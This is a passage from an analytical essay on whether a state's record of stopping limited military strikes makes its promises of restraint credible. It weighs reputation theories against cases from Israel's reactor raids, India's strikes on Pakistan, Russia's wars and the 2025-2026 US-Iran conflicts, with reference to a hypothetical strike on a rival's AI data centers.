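Jonathan Mercer, another political scientist, reached a similar conclusion through psychology. His book *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) starts from the idea that people can explain an act by the actor's character or by the circumstances. An official who thinks a rival gave way because it is timid will expect it to give way again. If the official thinks the rival gave way because its army was on the wrong frontier, the episode doesn't help predict what will happen when the army is on the right one. As Mitton summarizes the argument, a reputation forms only when observers use someone's character to predict future conduct.

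Mercer then argues that observers tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they like to circumstance. Adversaries can therefore easily get a reputation for resolve, because their firmness is unwelcome, but seldom one for weakness. Allies can get a reputation for weakness but seldom one for resolve. The last three rows of the table extend this reasoning to limited strikes.

| Conduct | Welcome to the observer? | Usual explanation | Reputation it earns |
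|---|---|---|---|
| An adversary stands firm | No | Character | Resolute |
| An adversary backs down | Yes | Circumstance | None |
| An ally stands firm | Yes | Circumstance | None |
| An ally backs down | No | Character | Irresolute |
| An adversary bombs a site | No | Character | Aggressive |
| An adversary stops when it could have gone on | Yes | Circumstance | None |
| An adversary breaks a promise to stop | No | Character | Treacherous |

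On this view, a state that carries out limited strikes can earn a bad reputation by breaking its promise of restraint but cannot earn a good one by keeping it. Its rival sees each bombing as typical of the state and attributes each halt to circumstances, such as a munitions shortage or pressure from an ally. Allies who wanted the strikes to continue may also take a halt as proof of weakness, so restraint can damage the state's standing with them without improving its standing with the rival.

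How far the psychology supports this depends on how strong the tendency is. A target that explains away every stop will learn nothing from a record of any length. A milder bias would only make the target overestimate how often expansive states stop. Suppose they stop 20 percent of the time but the target thinks they stop 60 percent of the time. One stop would then raise its belief that the attacker has limited aims from 50 to 60 percent instead of to 82, so it would still learn something from the record.

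It is also doubtful that an observer's explanation of an act depends mainly on whether he likes it. A general in the target state may have argued for years that the enemy will never stop, and his budget may depend on that argument. If the enemy then stops, the fact is unwelcome to him. If he explained unwelcome facts by character, he would have to conclude that the enemy is moderate, but surely he would say that it had run out of bombs. His prior belief about the enemy explains this better than his wishes do. If prior beliefs matter most, a government convinced of its rival's hostility will learn nothing from restraint, but one that is unsure could learn a good deal.

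Mercer studied the crises over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Agadir in 1911, and found that backing down did not lead a state's adversaries to discount its credibility. In the Bosnian crisis, for instance, Russia gave way to Austria-Hungary and Germany while it was still weak from its defeat by Japan. An observer with the bias Mercer describes would attribute the retreat to that weakness, but so would an unbiased observer, because Russia really was weak. Press's theory predicts the same judgment. The crises therefore count against the simplest version of the past-actions view but do not show that it fails because of wishful explanation. They also provide little direct evidence about restraint, because they involved states that retreated under pressure, whereas a limited strike ends when the stronger side chooses to stop.

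Austria-Hungary's conduct in the Balkans is a closer case. When it annexed Bosnia in 1908, it withdrew its garrisons from the Sanjak of Novi Pazar, a strip of Ottoman territory between Serbia and Montenegro, partly to show that it did not mean to push further into the Balkans. In July 1914, as it prepared to attack Serbia, it assured Russia that it wanted no Serbian territory. The earlier withdrawal seems not to have made this promise more believable, as Mercer would expect. But the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, objected that Austria could make Serbia a vassal without annexing any of it. His objection concerned what Austria stood to gain, which fits Press better. Sazonov was right to be wary, because Austrian ministers had privately agreed that other states might take parts of Serbia.

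Mercer's rule also has exceptions. Saddam welcomed the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia, so by Mercer's reasoning he should have attributed them to circumstances. Instead, he took them as evidence of what Americans were like.

### The record of American threats

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reports in *Doubling Down on Reputation* (2016) that the United States always followed through on the compellent threats it made in crises from 1945 to 2007. If that record had made new threats credible, they should usually have worked, but after the Cold War they failed more often than they succeeded. She argues that Saddam believed in 2003 that the United States would attack, and resisted anyway.

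She explains this by distinguishing three kinds of resolve, which observers judge separately: willingness to start military action, willingness to bear the burden of a long fight, and willingness to inflict violence. Targets believed that the United States had plenty of the first and doubted the other two. Bombing demands little of a country with such powerful forces, so a decision to bomb reveals little about what it would sacrifice to win. To illustrate, she imagines a president who authorizes air strikes in a small country's civil war, announces that they will last four weeks, and rules out ground troops from the start. The example is a thinly disguised account of the 2011 intervention in Libya.

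That president is promising a limited strike, and the target can infer from the limits both that the attack will end and that it can outlast the attack. If the target believes the four-week limit because it thinks the attacker cannot tolerate more, it may see little risk in hitting back. The promise is also harder to believe when the attacker can bomb from a safe distance. This lowers c, the cost of another round, so the attacker has less reason to stop than a state that must risk an army. Its rival might reasonably expect more air strikes and no invasion.

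If the United States had a perfect record of following through, Pfundstein Chamberlain's cases include no broken threats to compare with the kept ones, so she cannot use them to measure how much harm a broken threat would have done. The cases do show that a reliable record is not enough to make a threat work. She accepts that few states would take US demands seriously if the United States never followed through on anything. She is arguing against the narrower "take-action" theory, which holds that the United States must carry out every threat today so that others believe its threats tomorrow.

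In a commentary for an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Todd Sechser lists rival explanations of why strong states struggle to coerce weak ones. One is that American reluctance to kill civilians lets adversaries use civilians as shields. Sechser's own explanation is that targets fight to protect their reputations, hoping to deter later challenges from the same state. On this account, the strong state's threat lacks a believable promise that the first demand will be the last. The failed threats Pfundstein Chamberlain studies would then be partly failures of assurance, which a record of carrying out threats could not repair.

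### Where beliefs about interests come from

In reply to Pfundstein Chamberlain, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo pointed out that past conduct can shape a leader's view of an opponent without being mentioned again, and her own account of Saddam supports their point. She says he thought the United States would attack but would be unwilling to do what was needed to overthrow him, because he had watched its earlier withdrawals. By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that earlier conduct had helped shape his view, and they mostly disagreed about whether following through matters in itself.

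Harvey and Mitton make the same objection to Press. They argue that he separates power and interests from past conduct even though each helps observers estimate the other, and that no serious deterrence theorist ever claimed that credibility depends on past conduct alone. In their account, adversaries used what the United States had done in Bosnia from 1992 to 1995 to judge how much it cared about Kosovo in 1999. Schelling, whom Press treats as the source of the past-actions view, did not hold that extreme position either. Mitton points out that Schelling thought saving face was sometimes worth some loss and risk, but not always.

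In the data center case, a past record helps the rival estimate V. The rival can see what is left to destroy and roughly what the attacker would lose by striking again, but must infer how much the attacker wants. If the attacker once stopped when it could have destroyed more with little loss, that is evidence that V was small then, but it may not be small now. If the earlier strike hit military sites, the attacker may have cared little about those but may care a great deal about a rival's lead in AI. The current-interests view holds up well here, because a record shows what a state wanted at the time, and those aims can change faster than its reputation.

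A record of restraint adds almost nothing when the target already knows the attacker's interests well, through years of close observation or good intelligence, so Press's account should be nearly right in those cases. When the target knows little about those interests, the record may be one of the few things it has to go on.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that reputation matters most before a crisis, when a leader wondering whether to challenge another state has little else to judge by. Once the crisis starts, diplomacy and troop movements provide new evidence, and the past matters less. They add that leaders often adjust their demands to the opponent's reputation in advance. A state known to be stubborn receives smaller demands, so studies that look only at who wins crises will tend to miss the effect of reputation.

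Press's argument may fit less well when a rival is deciding how to respond to a strike on its data centers, even though the rival is already in a crisis. Fresh evidence does less to settle doubts about restraint than doubts about resolve. A state can show resolve in a day by mobilizing troops. It can send its bombers home to show that it has finished, but they can return just as quickly, and each quiet day shows only that it has not attacked again so far. A rival with only a few days to decide may have to rely more on the attacker's record than the leaders Press studied did in Berlin.

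Mitton proposes that reputations matter most when the same two parties expect to face each other again, which Schelling called continuous negotiation, and in crises that closely resemble earlier ones. A country that has bombed the same rival twice easily meets the first condition, whatever the targets were.

### Experiments and a third school

Experiments can change a state's record while holding its interests fixed, which historical cases rarely allow. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo used a conjoint design, in which researchers show people profiles that differ at random on many features and work out how much each feature affects their choices. They asked American adults which of two countries in a dispute would be more likely to stand firm. The profiles varied the countries' military capabilities, stakes in the dispute,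 type of government, past behavior, signals sent and leaders' backgrounds.

Respondents relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, the factors that matter in deterrence theory, so the paper calls these respondents "intuitive deterrence theorists". The experiment varied the features independently, and a country's record affected judgments even when respondents also had information about its power and stakes. That contradicts the strict form of Press's theory, at least for members of the public answering a survey, but it doesn't show that a president with nuclear weapons aimed at him would judge the same way. Respondents also rated democracies as less resolved than autocracies, contrary to the theory that democratic leaders are more credible because voters punish them for backing down. The same prejudice might make a democracy's promise to stop more believable, but the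 experiment asked only about standing firm.

In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler found that by 2021 new books were approaching agreement that reputation matters, and were working out when observers are most likely to use it. They criticized this work for focusing on the situation and paying too little attention to the psychology of the person judging. Mercer had made that psychology central in 1996, and his claim about how governments explain an enemy's restraint still lacks a good direct test.

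*Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, 2026), published during the American and Israeli war against Iran, describes three schools of thought identified by Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Hawkish reputation theory holds that a state that backs down will suffer for it later. Skeptical theory holds that conflicts differ too much for past behavior to be a guide. Schwartz's own dovish theory holds that reputation matters but that fighting to protect it can backfire, because a costly war may turn the public and leaders against the next one. He bases this on survey experiments in the United States and Britain, statistical analysis and historical cases. He expects such war weariness when a war aims at regime change, involves few direct security interests, brings high casualties or expense, or ends in defeat.

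This means past conduct matters in a way that neither Press nor his critics emphasize. An earlier war may change what the state itself is willing to do, so a target that looks only at the present would still see the war's effects. A government whose voters are sick of war can promise to stop and be believed, even by a rival that thinks its aims are unlimited. But a short, cheap and successful strike on a few data centers, by a state that sees a rival's AI program as a direct danger to its security, would meet none of Schwartz's four conditions. The state would stop with its public content and its forces intact, and the experience would not make it more reluctant to strike again.

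## Earlier cases of states that struck, stopped and struck again

Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria, India's strikes on Pakistan, and Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine show how governments have interpreted a rival's decision to stop. The useful facts in each case are where the striking state stopped, what others expected it to do next and why, and what it then did.

Three selected cases cannot show how often limited strikes stay limited. India and Russia are familiar examples partly because they struck again, and states that struck only once are studied less. Much of the evidence also consists of public statements, and a government that has just been bombed may have reasons to sound calmer or more alarmed than it is.

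### Israel's raids on two reactors

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad that Iranian jets had damaged the previous autumn. Israel did not bomb Iraq's nuclear program again, but it had not promised to stop. Prime Minister Menachem Begin declared that Israel would not let any enemy in the region acquire nuclear weapons, a policy that became known as the Begin doctrine. At most, Iraq could take this as an assurance that Israel would not strike again if Iraq did not rebuild.

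Saddam Hussein did not draw even that conclusion from the raid. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) translates recordings of his meetings with advisers. About a week after the raid, he told them that Israel would not be satisfied even if every Arab state recognized it and bowed to it. He said it would then demand a new route for a Saudi road, a ban on physics and chemistry classes, and the replacement of kings, ministers and perhaps the head of an elementary school. Later that year he called a nuclear attack on Baghdad "a strong possibility". His housing minister reported 35 finished shelters for 1,500 people each, and Saddam wanted gas masks for the whole population.

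Saddam Hussein reasoned mainly from what he thought Israel wanted, which was to hold back Iraqi science and keep Iraq busy with its war against Iran. He gave Israel no credit for stopping after one building. His mind was probably closed on the subject, since he treated *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish conspiracy, as a reliable guide to Israeli aims. If he had seen a 5 percent chance that Israel's aims were limited, and had thought an expansionist state would stop only 20 percent of the time, a single stop would have raised that chance to only about one in five.

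As Mercer's theory predicts, Saddam learned nothing from Israel stopping after its strike on Osirak, but he did learn from Israeli conduct that was worse than he expected. In October 1985, Israeli jets bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization in Tunis. Saddam told his advisers that Israel used car bombs and piracy, but that he had not thought it would attack a country merely for hosting an organization. He predicted that Israel would one day order Iraq to replace its president and would demolish its palaces if it refused.

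After the raid, Iraq concealed its new nuclear facilities to avoid another Israeli attack, and the details came out only after the Gulf War of 1991, according to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran’s nuclear programme* (2024). Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The ten years without another Israeli strike are therefore weak evidence of Israel's aims, since it could hardly have bombed facilities it had not found.

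Israel's second raid, just after midnight on September 6, 2007, destroyed al-Kibar, a reactor that Syria was building in its eastern desert with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had proposed giving Syria an ultimatum to dismantle it. Herzog (2018), who was chief of staff to Israel's defense minister, recalls in *Israel’s 2007 Strike on Syrian Nuclear Reactor* that Israeli officials feared Bashar al-Assad would use the time to conceal and protect the building. Israel therefore bombed the reactor without first trying to coerce Syria into dismantling it.

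The Israelis relied on Syria's record of restraint, not their own, when they expected Assad not to retaliate. Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, reports that they took Assad's decision to stay out of Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah as a sign that he wanted to avoid fighting Israel directly. Psychologists who had profiled him advised that he might let the attack pass if Israel did not publicly claim it. The planners called this leaving him a "zone of denial", and chose a small raid over a wide one for the same reason.

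Michael Hayden, who was director of the CIA at the time of the raid, told Ynet that his experts had expected an American strike on the reactor to lead Assad into all-out war, and that the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had been right to expect restraint. Israel also allowed for its forecast being wrong. The cabinet's order mentioned the possibility of war, and the army was preparing for retaliation while it kept the raid secret, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007*.

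Assad held back, and Israel's silence probably helped. Syria's news agency claimed that air defenses had driven the planes off after they dropped munitions on empty land. Assad later told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building. After Washington published its evidence of a reactor in April 2008, he still insisted in an interview that the site had been unfinished and empty, according to Reuters' *Syria's President Assad tells newspaper bombed site not nuclear*. Because he denied having a reactor, he could not easily retaliate for its destruction. Other governments did not press the subject either, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Airstrike on Syria’s Reactor* contrasts their near silence with the outcry of 1981.

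Syria was also weak. About a month after the raid, The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria still weighs retaliation for Israeli raid* described the country as no match for Israel's military. Officials in Damascus said they were preparing to answer another strike with the guerrilla tactics of their ally Hezbollah. Syria had not retaliated, but its officials were not assuming Israel had finished. A government may choose not to retaliate because it would lose the war, even if it doesn't believe the attacker's promises.

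Israel may also have given Syria an explicit assurance. Ynet's *A strike in the desert*, which summarizes a *Der Spiegel* investigation, says that Prime Minister Ehud Olmert briefed his Turkish counterpart, Recep Tayyip Erdogan, immediately after the raid. Erdogan was to tell Assad that Israel would not tolerate a Syrian nuclear facility but planned no further military action in the immediate future. Makovsky, however, dates the briefing to October 23, nearly seven weeks after the raid. If he is right and there was no earlier message, the assurance cannot explain Assad's restraint in the first weeks, when the risk of war was greatest.

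None of these accounts mentions Assad or his officials referring to Osirak. That doesn't prove they ignored it, for the reason Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo gave about the Falklands, but the current-interests view explains the outcome even if they did. Israel had destroyed the one reactor it knew about, so it had little left to gain from a second raid, and Syria had a great deal to lose by fighting. The past-actions view predicts the same outcome, because Israel had also stopped after destroying Iraq's reactor. Syrian records, if any survived the fall of Assad's government in December 2024, could distinguish the two views by showing whether his advisers discussed Osirak in the days after the raid, or only the balance of forces.

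Israel never bombed another Syrian reactor, but it did use force in Syria again. In August 2008, snipers killed General Mohammed Suleiman, one of the few officials thought to have known about al-Kibar. Makovsky attributes the killing, which Israel did not acknowledge, to the Mossad and Israeli naval commandos. Syria's civil war later made Israeli attacks easier, and Israel thought them more necessary because weapons were passing through Syria to Hezbollah. DW's *Assad warns Israel over strikes* (2013) reports that Israel had bombed targets near Damascus the month before and that Assad had promised to respond "next time". By 2018, as Ynet noted, Israel had operated in Syria "time and again" and Syria had still not retaliated for the 2007 raid. A prediction in 2007 that Israel would leave Syria's nuclear program alone should therefore not have been extended to other uses of force in Syria.

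### India's moving limit

India's three strikes on Pakistan raise the same difficulty more sharply, because each ended quickly but went further than the one before. All three followed attacks that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. The Line of Control in the table is the de facto border that divides Kashmir between the two countries.

| Year | Attack that prompted it | What India hit | How Pakistan responded |
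|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Uri, 19 soldiers killed | Militant staging posts just across the Line of Control | Denied that the raid had taken place |
| 2019 | Pulwama, 40 paramilitary police killed | An alleged militant camp near Balakot, outside Kashmir | Sent its own jets the next day, shot down an Indian aircraft and captured the pilot |
| 2025 | Pahalgam, 26 civilians killed | Nine sites in Pakistani Kashmir and Punjab, then air bases across Pakistan | Shot down Indian aircraft, then attacked Indian bases with drones and missiles |

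In 2016 the Indian army announced that the operation was over and that it had no plans to continue, and it kept its word. Pakistan said there had been only the usual firing across the line, which had killed two of its soldiers. This gave Pakistan a way to avoid retaliating, much like Assad's, although India had publicized the raid and Pakistan had to issue the denial itself. India's 2019 air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory was harder to explain away. Pakistan said the bombs had fallen on an empty hillside, but it still retaliated.

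That retaliation does not show that Pakistan disbelieved India's promise to stop. Its leaders may have accepted that the Balakot raid was over and still feared that, if they did not retaliate, India would bomb them after every future attack in Kashmir. A promise that covers only the present strike does not ease that fear. In February 2020, Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who had long run the organization that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, described the country's policy for responding to such strikes as "quid pro quo plus", meaning that it would hit back somewhat harder than it had been hit.

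Two accounts suggest that Pakistani leaders expected a further Indian attack during the 2019 crisis. Ayaz Sadiq, an opposition politician, told parliament in 2020 that the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, had warned a closed meeting that India would attack that night unless Pakistan released the captured pilot. The government rejected his account, and he had political reasons to make the government look frightened. But Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner in Islamabad at the time, has also written that Pakistani officials feared an imminent missile attack. If these accounts are right, the fact that India had stopped after its 2016 strikes did little to reassure Pakistani leaders once Pakistan had retaliated in 2019. Pakistan released the pilot, and the crisis ended without a missile attack. In April 2019, Qureshi said publicly that Pakistan had reliable intelligence of another Indian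 attack planned for later that month, but no attack came.

After the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, Pakistani ministers again predicted an Indian strike, and this time they were right. India struck nine sites on May 7 and called its action "focused, measured and non-escalatory". It said it had avoided Pakistani military facilities and would respond if Pakistan attacked Indian ones. Within three days it was bombing Pakistani air bases, including one beside army headquarters in Rawalpindi. India said it was answering Pakistani attacks, while Pakistan said India had escalated. India's assurance depended on Pakistan not retaliating, and Pakistan did, so the crisis does not show whether India would otherwise have stopped at the nine sites.

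India's operations ended within days on all three occasions, but both later operations went beyond the limit India had observed before. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate from so short a record by adding one imagined success and one imagined failure. On that rule, the chance that the next operation would also end within days is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent, and the chance that it would go no further than the last is (0 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 25 percent. These figures show little more than that the same history can both reassure and alarm. The 80 percent estimate also counts stops that India did not make alone, since the release of the pilot helped end the crisis of 2019 and American diplomacy helped end that of 2025.

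Pakistan's senior officers seem to have drawn the alarming conclusion. At the end of May 2025, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, the chairman of the joint chiefs, said in Singapore that the next conflict would not be confined to Kashmir and could extend to all of both countries. He had a reason to stress the danger, because Pakistan wants other states to mediate over Kashmir and India does not. But he had less need to infer India's intentions than Saddam had to infer Israel's. In a speech on May 12, Prime Minister Narendra Modi had listed the three operations as steps in a single policy, called the latest a "new normal", and said that India had only paused. A leader who presents his record this way is using it as a threat, and he gives up any reassurance his earlier stops might have provided.

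The past-actions view therefore fits Pakistan's expectations fairly well, provided that Pakistan was judging by how India's strikes had escalated and not by how many times India had stopped. On the current-interests view, Pakistan expected harsher strikes because India had acquired better weapons and its government saw political gains in them. The timing of Pakistan's preparations could help distinguish the two explanations. India received its first French Rafale fighters in 2020 and its first Russian S-400 air defense systems at the end of 2021. If Pakistani planners began preparing for attacks deep in Punjab in 2019, soon after Balakot, they were probably extrapolating from what India had done. Preparations that began only as the new weapons arrived were more likely a response to India's power.

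### Russia's limited wars

Russia also went further each time, but it broke some of its promises. On August 12, 2008, after five days of war in Georgia, President Dmitry Medvedev announced that Russia had achieved its aim and was ending the operation. Russian troops had advanced well beyond the breakaway region of South Ossetia but stopped short of Georgia's capital, Tbilisi. Two weeks later Russia recognized South Ossetia and another breakaway region, Abkhazia, as independent states, and it kept troops in both.

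Observers disagreed at once about what the stop meant. On the day of Medvedev's announcement, the Polish president, Lech Kaczyński, told a crowd in Tbilisi that Georgia was the target that day, Ukraine would be next, and the Baltic states and perhaps Poland would follow. Many Western European governments treated the war as a local quarrel and soon resumed normal business with Moscow. Kaczyński had seen the same stop, but he evidently thought that an expansionist Russia would have halted there too.

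Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, told German television later that month that Crimea was not disputed territory and that Russia had long recognized Ukraine's borders. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. In his speech announcing the annexation, Putin told Ukrainians not to believe people who said that other regions would follow, because Russia did not want to divide their country. Within weeks, Russian-backed armed groups were seizing towns in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. Russia sent regular troops that August but denied doing so. A second ceasefire agreement was signed in Minsk in February 2015. Russian and separatist forces captured the town of Debaltseve days after the truce took effect, but the agreement largely froze the front line after that.

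By 2021, Russia had a record of stopping well short of what its army could take, but also a record of false assurances. These records gave conflicting evidence about whether to believe Russia when it gathered more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine late that year and denied that it meant to invade.

Many leaders expected either no attack or another limited one. In January 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said he saw no greater escalation than during a similar buildup the previous spring, which had ended with Russia announcing a withdrawal. He also suggested that Russia might try to occupy the city of Kharkiv, near the border. Ukraine kept many of its best troops in the east, and when Russia invaded, its forces north of Kyiv heavily outnumbered the defenders. But Kyrylo Budanov, Ukraine's head of military intelligence, had warned in November that Russia was preparing to attack from several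 directions.

Zelensky's public calm is a poor guide to what he believed. He said in August 2022 that he had avoided stronger warnings partly because panic would have cost the economy about 7 billion dollars a month. European leaders' statements are a poor guide too. Angela Merkel, who helped negotiate the Minsk agreements as German chancellor, said in late 2022 that they had been an attempt to give Ukraine time to become stronger, which suggests she never thought Russia's aims were satisfied. But she may have been reinterpreting a failed policy in hindsight, since German companies had signed up to a new gas pipeline from Russia within months of the 2015 agreement.

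The French judgment is easier to classify as reasoning from current interests. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the defense staff, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that American officials had expected an invasion, while French intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other ways to bring down Zelensky. The French estimate of the cost was sound, but Putin seems to have expected Kyiv to fall within days. In the condition r × V > c, c is the cost the striking state expects, so a target can weigh a rival's interests correctly and still misjudge what its leader will do. The French could also have given more weight to r, since the Minsk agreements had not given Russia control over Ukraine's foreign policy and Putin still lacked most of what he wanted.

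On February 24, 2022, Putin announced a "special military operation" and said that Russia had no plans to occupy Ukrainian territory. That September he declared four more Ukrainian regions part of Russia.

Russia's past halts suggested a short war over a limited area, but there were also reasons to worry. Each war had gone further than the last, and there were the earlier promises about Crimea and the Donbas. The record alone could not have shown that Russia would next try to take Kyiv. American officials predicted that from troop movements and secret intelligence about Russian plans, so the best forecast came from present evidence, as Press would expect.

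It is harder to say which view explains the governments that were surprised. French officials seem to fit Press's theory, while Zelensky's comparison with the previous spring relied on the past. Dated internal assessments from Kyiv, Paris and Berlin would help, because Russia's record stayed the same through that winter while its force on the border kept growing. If officials were judging Russia by its power, their estimates of the likelihood of a full invasion should have risen steadily as troops and field hospitals arrived. If they were relying on the record, their estimates would have stayed low until the last few days, and they would have cited Minsk or the 2021 false alarm as reasons.

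## The United States and Iran, 2025 to 2026

Russia's wars were years apart, and several of the governments judging them changed in between. The United States attacked Iran twice in just over eight months under the same president, so Iran is the closest recent test of how a target judges an attacker that stopped only a short time before.

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites. On June 22, American bombers struck three nuclear facilities, at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The next day, after giving warning, Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A U.S.-sponsored ceasefire took effect on June 24. In his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Iran* (2025), Trump called the American strike "limited in scope and purpose" and noted that it had not targeted Iranian troops. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, said the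 operation was "not about regime change", according to Axios' *Trump administration says U.S. does not seek regime change in Iran* (2025). The United States did not attack Iran again until February 28, 2026.

### What the first strike promised

These statements described one operation, and the United States kept to them. It never promised not to bomb Iran again. On the night of the strike Trump warned that later attacks would be far greater if Iran did not make peace, and within a week he told reporters that he would bomb again if Iran resumed enriching uranium to a worrying level.

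Iranian officials had a different grievance, the timing of the attacks. Israel had attacked days before a planned round of US-Iran nuclear talks. The White House then gave Iran two weeks to make a deal, but American bombers arrived within days. According to a Wall Street Journal report that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, this left Tehran wary of Trump's diplomatic deadlines.

Soon after the ceasefire, the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, set a condition for new talks. Daily Sabah's *Iran sets full security guarantee as precondition for US nuclear talks* describes this as a demand for a guarantee against any further American attack, but Araghchi said only that Iran would first have to be sure that the United States would not attack it again "during the negotiations". Washington had just kept its word about the extent of a strike, but in Iran's view it had also used diplomacy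 as cover for one.

Iran returned to indirect talks in February 2026 without publicly obtaining any such guarantee. Araghchi's condition may have been a bargaining position all along. Iran may also have decided that, with American ships and aircraft gathering nearby, refusing to talk was more dangerous than talking.

### The limited strike that Washington discussed

That February the Trump administration debated another limited strike. The Wall Street Journal reported that the opening attack would hit a few military or government sites to force Iran to accept American terms on its nuclear program. If Iran still refused to end enrichment, the United States would follow with a broad campaign that might aim to topple the government. Raddatz, Flaherty and Martinez (2026) described the smaller option as a way to improve the American negotiating position in *Trump considering initial limited strike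 against Iran, source says*. When asked on February 20 whether he was considering a limited strike to press Iran into a deal, Trump answered, "I guess I can say I am considering" it (Reuters, *Trump says he is considering limited military strike on Iran*, 2026).

The June 2025 strike was mostly brute force, meant to destroy three facilities whether or not Iran cooperated. The option under discussion in February 2026 was compellence, backed by the threat of a second, larger attack. Iran could learn little from the eight quiet months after the June strike about whether the United States would stop after a compellent one, when stopping would depend on Iran giving up enrichment. Washington also wanted to discuss Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in the region, so Iran could not be sure that a concession on enrichment would be enough.

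Iranian officials said repeatedly that they would not recognize any strike as limited. On January 23 a senior official told Reuters that "this time" Iran would treat any attack as all-out war, whether "limited, unlimited, surgical, kinetic, whatever they call it" (Nichols, *Iran will treat any attack as 'all-out war against us'*, 2026). Five days later Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, called the limited strike "an illusion" in a post translated by JNS. Iran International's *US limited strike on Iran could turn into regional conflict* (2026) quotes an official in Khamenei's office who warned that a war the enemy thought it could control might become unlimited. By February 23 the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, was telling reporters "there is no limited strike" (Dawn, *Iran says any US attack including limited strikes*, 2026).

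These statements are poor evidence of what Iranian leaders believed. Even a government that privately expected a small attack to stay small would have had good reason to deny it, because admitting that it would absorb such an attack would make launching one less risky. In terms of the condition r × V > c, Iran was trying to raise c, the losses the attacker expected. Shamkhani wrote his post in Hebrew and threatened Tel Aviv, so he plainly meant Israelis to read it. The words "this time" are more revealing because they imply that Iran had treated the American strike of June 2025 as something less than all-out war, which fits the warning it gave before firing on the base in Qatar.

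### Expecting a slightly larger war

Outside official statements, many people expected something between a single raid and a war for the regime's survival. Eight days before the attack, Vatanka (2026) wrote in *Iran considers its response to potential renewed US-Israeli strikes* that Iranian officials and analysts expected a short, intense campaign against Iran's missiles. He said many analysts thought the most likely scenario was a conflict larger than the 12-day war of 2025 but well short of an invasion. Trump could then "walk away, as he has in other instances". Vatanka thought Tehran might even prefer such strikes to the concessions Washington wanted, as long as the United States did not use them to bring down the government. Mostafa Khoshcheshm, an analyst close to the Iranian establishment, warned against taking war lightly but still thought Trump wanted only an easy show of force.

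The forecast was for a war that went a little further than the last one, much as Pakistani officers had expected after India's strikes. It was wrong, because the war lasted nearly six weeks and the attackers killed Khamenei on its first day.

The evidence at the time pointed to a larger attack. Farhadi (2026), in *US-Iran nuclear talks*, reported that the United States had moved its largest force into the Middle East since the Iraq War of 2003. TRT World's *Trump weighs broader attack on Iran if limited strike and talks fail* (2026) relayed a New York Times account of plans that could end in an attempt to topple Iran's leaders. A government that judged by power and interests alone would have taken these signs seriously. Vatanka describes Iranian elites who did, fearing that air strikes would be combined with an effort to stir up an uprising. But anyone who trusted the pattern of 2025 had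 reason to discount the larger plans as a pressure tactic.

Iran's leaders also gave their enemies little credit for having stopped. According to Vatanka, they concluded from the 2025 war that deterrence had forced Israel to halt, rather than restraint or Trump's intervention. Mercer's theory predicts this, because observers attribute an adversary's welcome conduct to its circumstances. The explanation flattered Iran's commanders, but it had some basis, since Iranian missiles and drones had killed at least 29 people in Israel. If missiles had ended the last war, Iran could not safely bargain them away before the next one, so the attackers' decision to stop had made Iran more reluctant to give up the weapons they most wanted it to surrender.

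### Deceived twice

The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, two days after American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva had tentatively agreed to continue talks the following week. Trump's report to Congress was much broader than the 2025 letter. According to Lawfare, he cited the protection of American forces and the homeland, spoke of neutralizing Iran's "malign activities", and said that American forces remained ready for further action. Hegseth again denied that the aim was regime change, but this time added that "the regime sure did change", according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*.

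The second campaign was not mainly an attempt to finish the first. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War*, found that the attackers paid little attention to Iran's remaining nuclear sites in the first four weeks, although Israel hit the entrances to the enrichment plant at Natanz. They did not attack the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran was probably storing more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. American intelligence agencies reported in March that Iran had intended to recover from the damage of 2025, but did not indicate that it had resumed enrichment. An Iranian analyst who estimated the risk of another attack only from how much of the nuclear program had survived would have missed most of what the United States and Israel meant to hit.

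Iran retaliated against Israel and against targets in Gulf states, including data centers. By March 11 it was telling intermediaries that a ceasefire would require an American guarantee that neither the United States nor Israel would strike it in the future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Says Truce Depends on US, Israel Pledging No Future Strikes* (2026). Iranian officials were particularly worried that Israel would attack again after the war. Even with a good American record of restraint, an American promise alone could not settle that worry, because Israel would also have to keep it.

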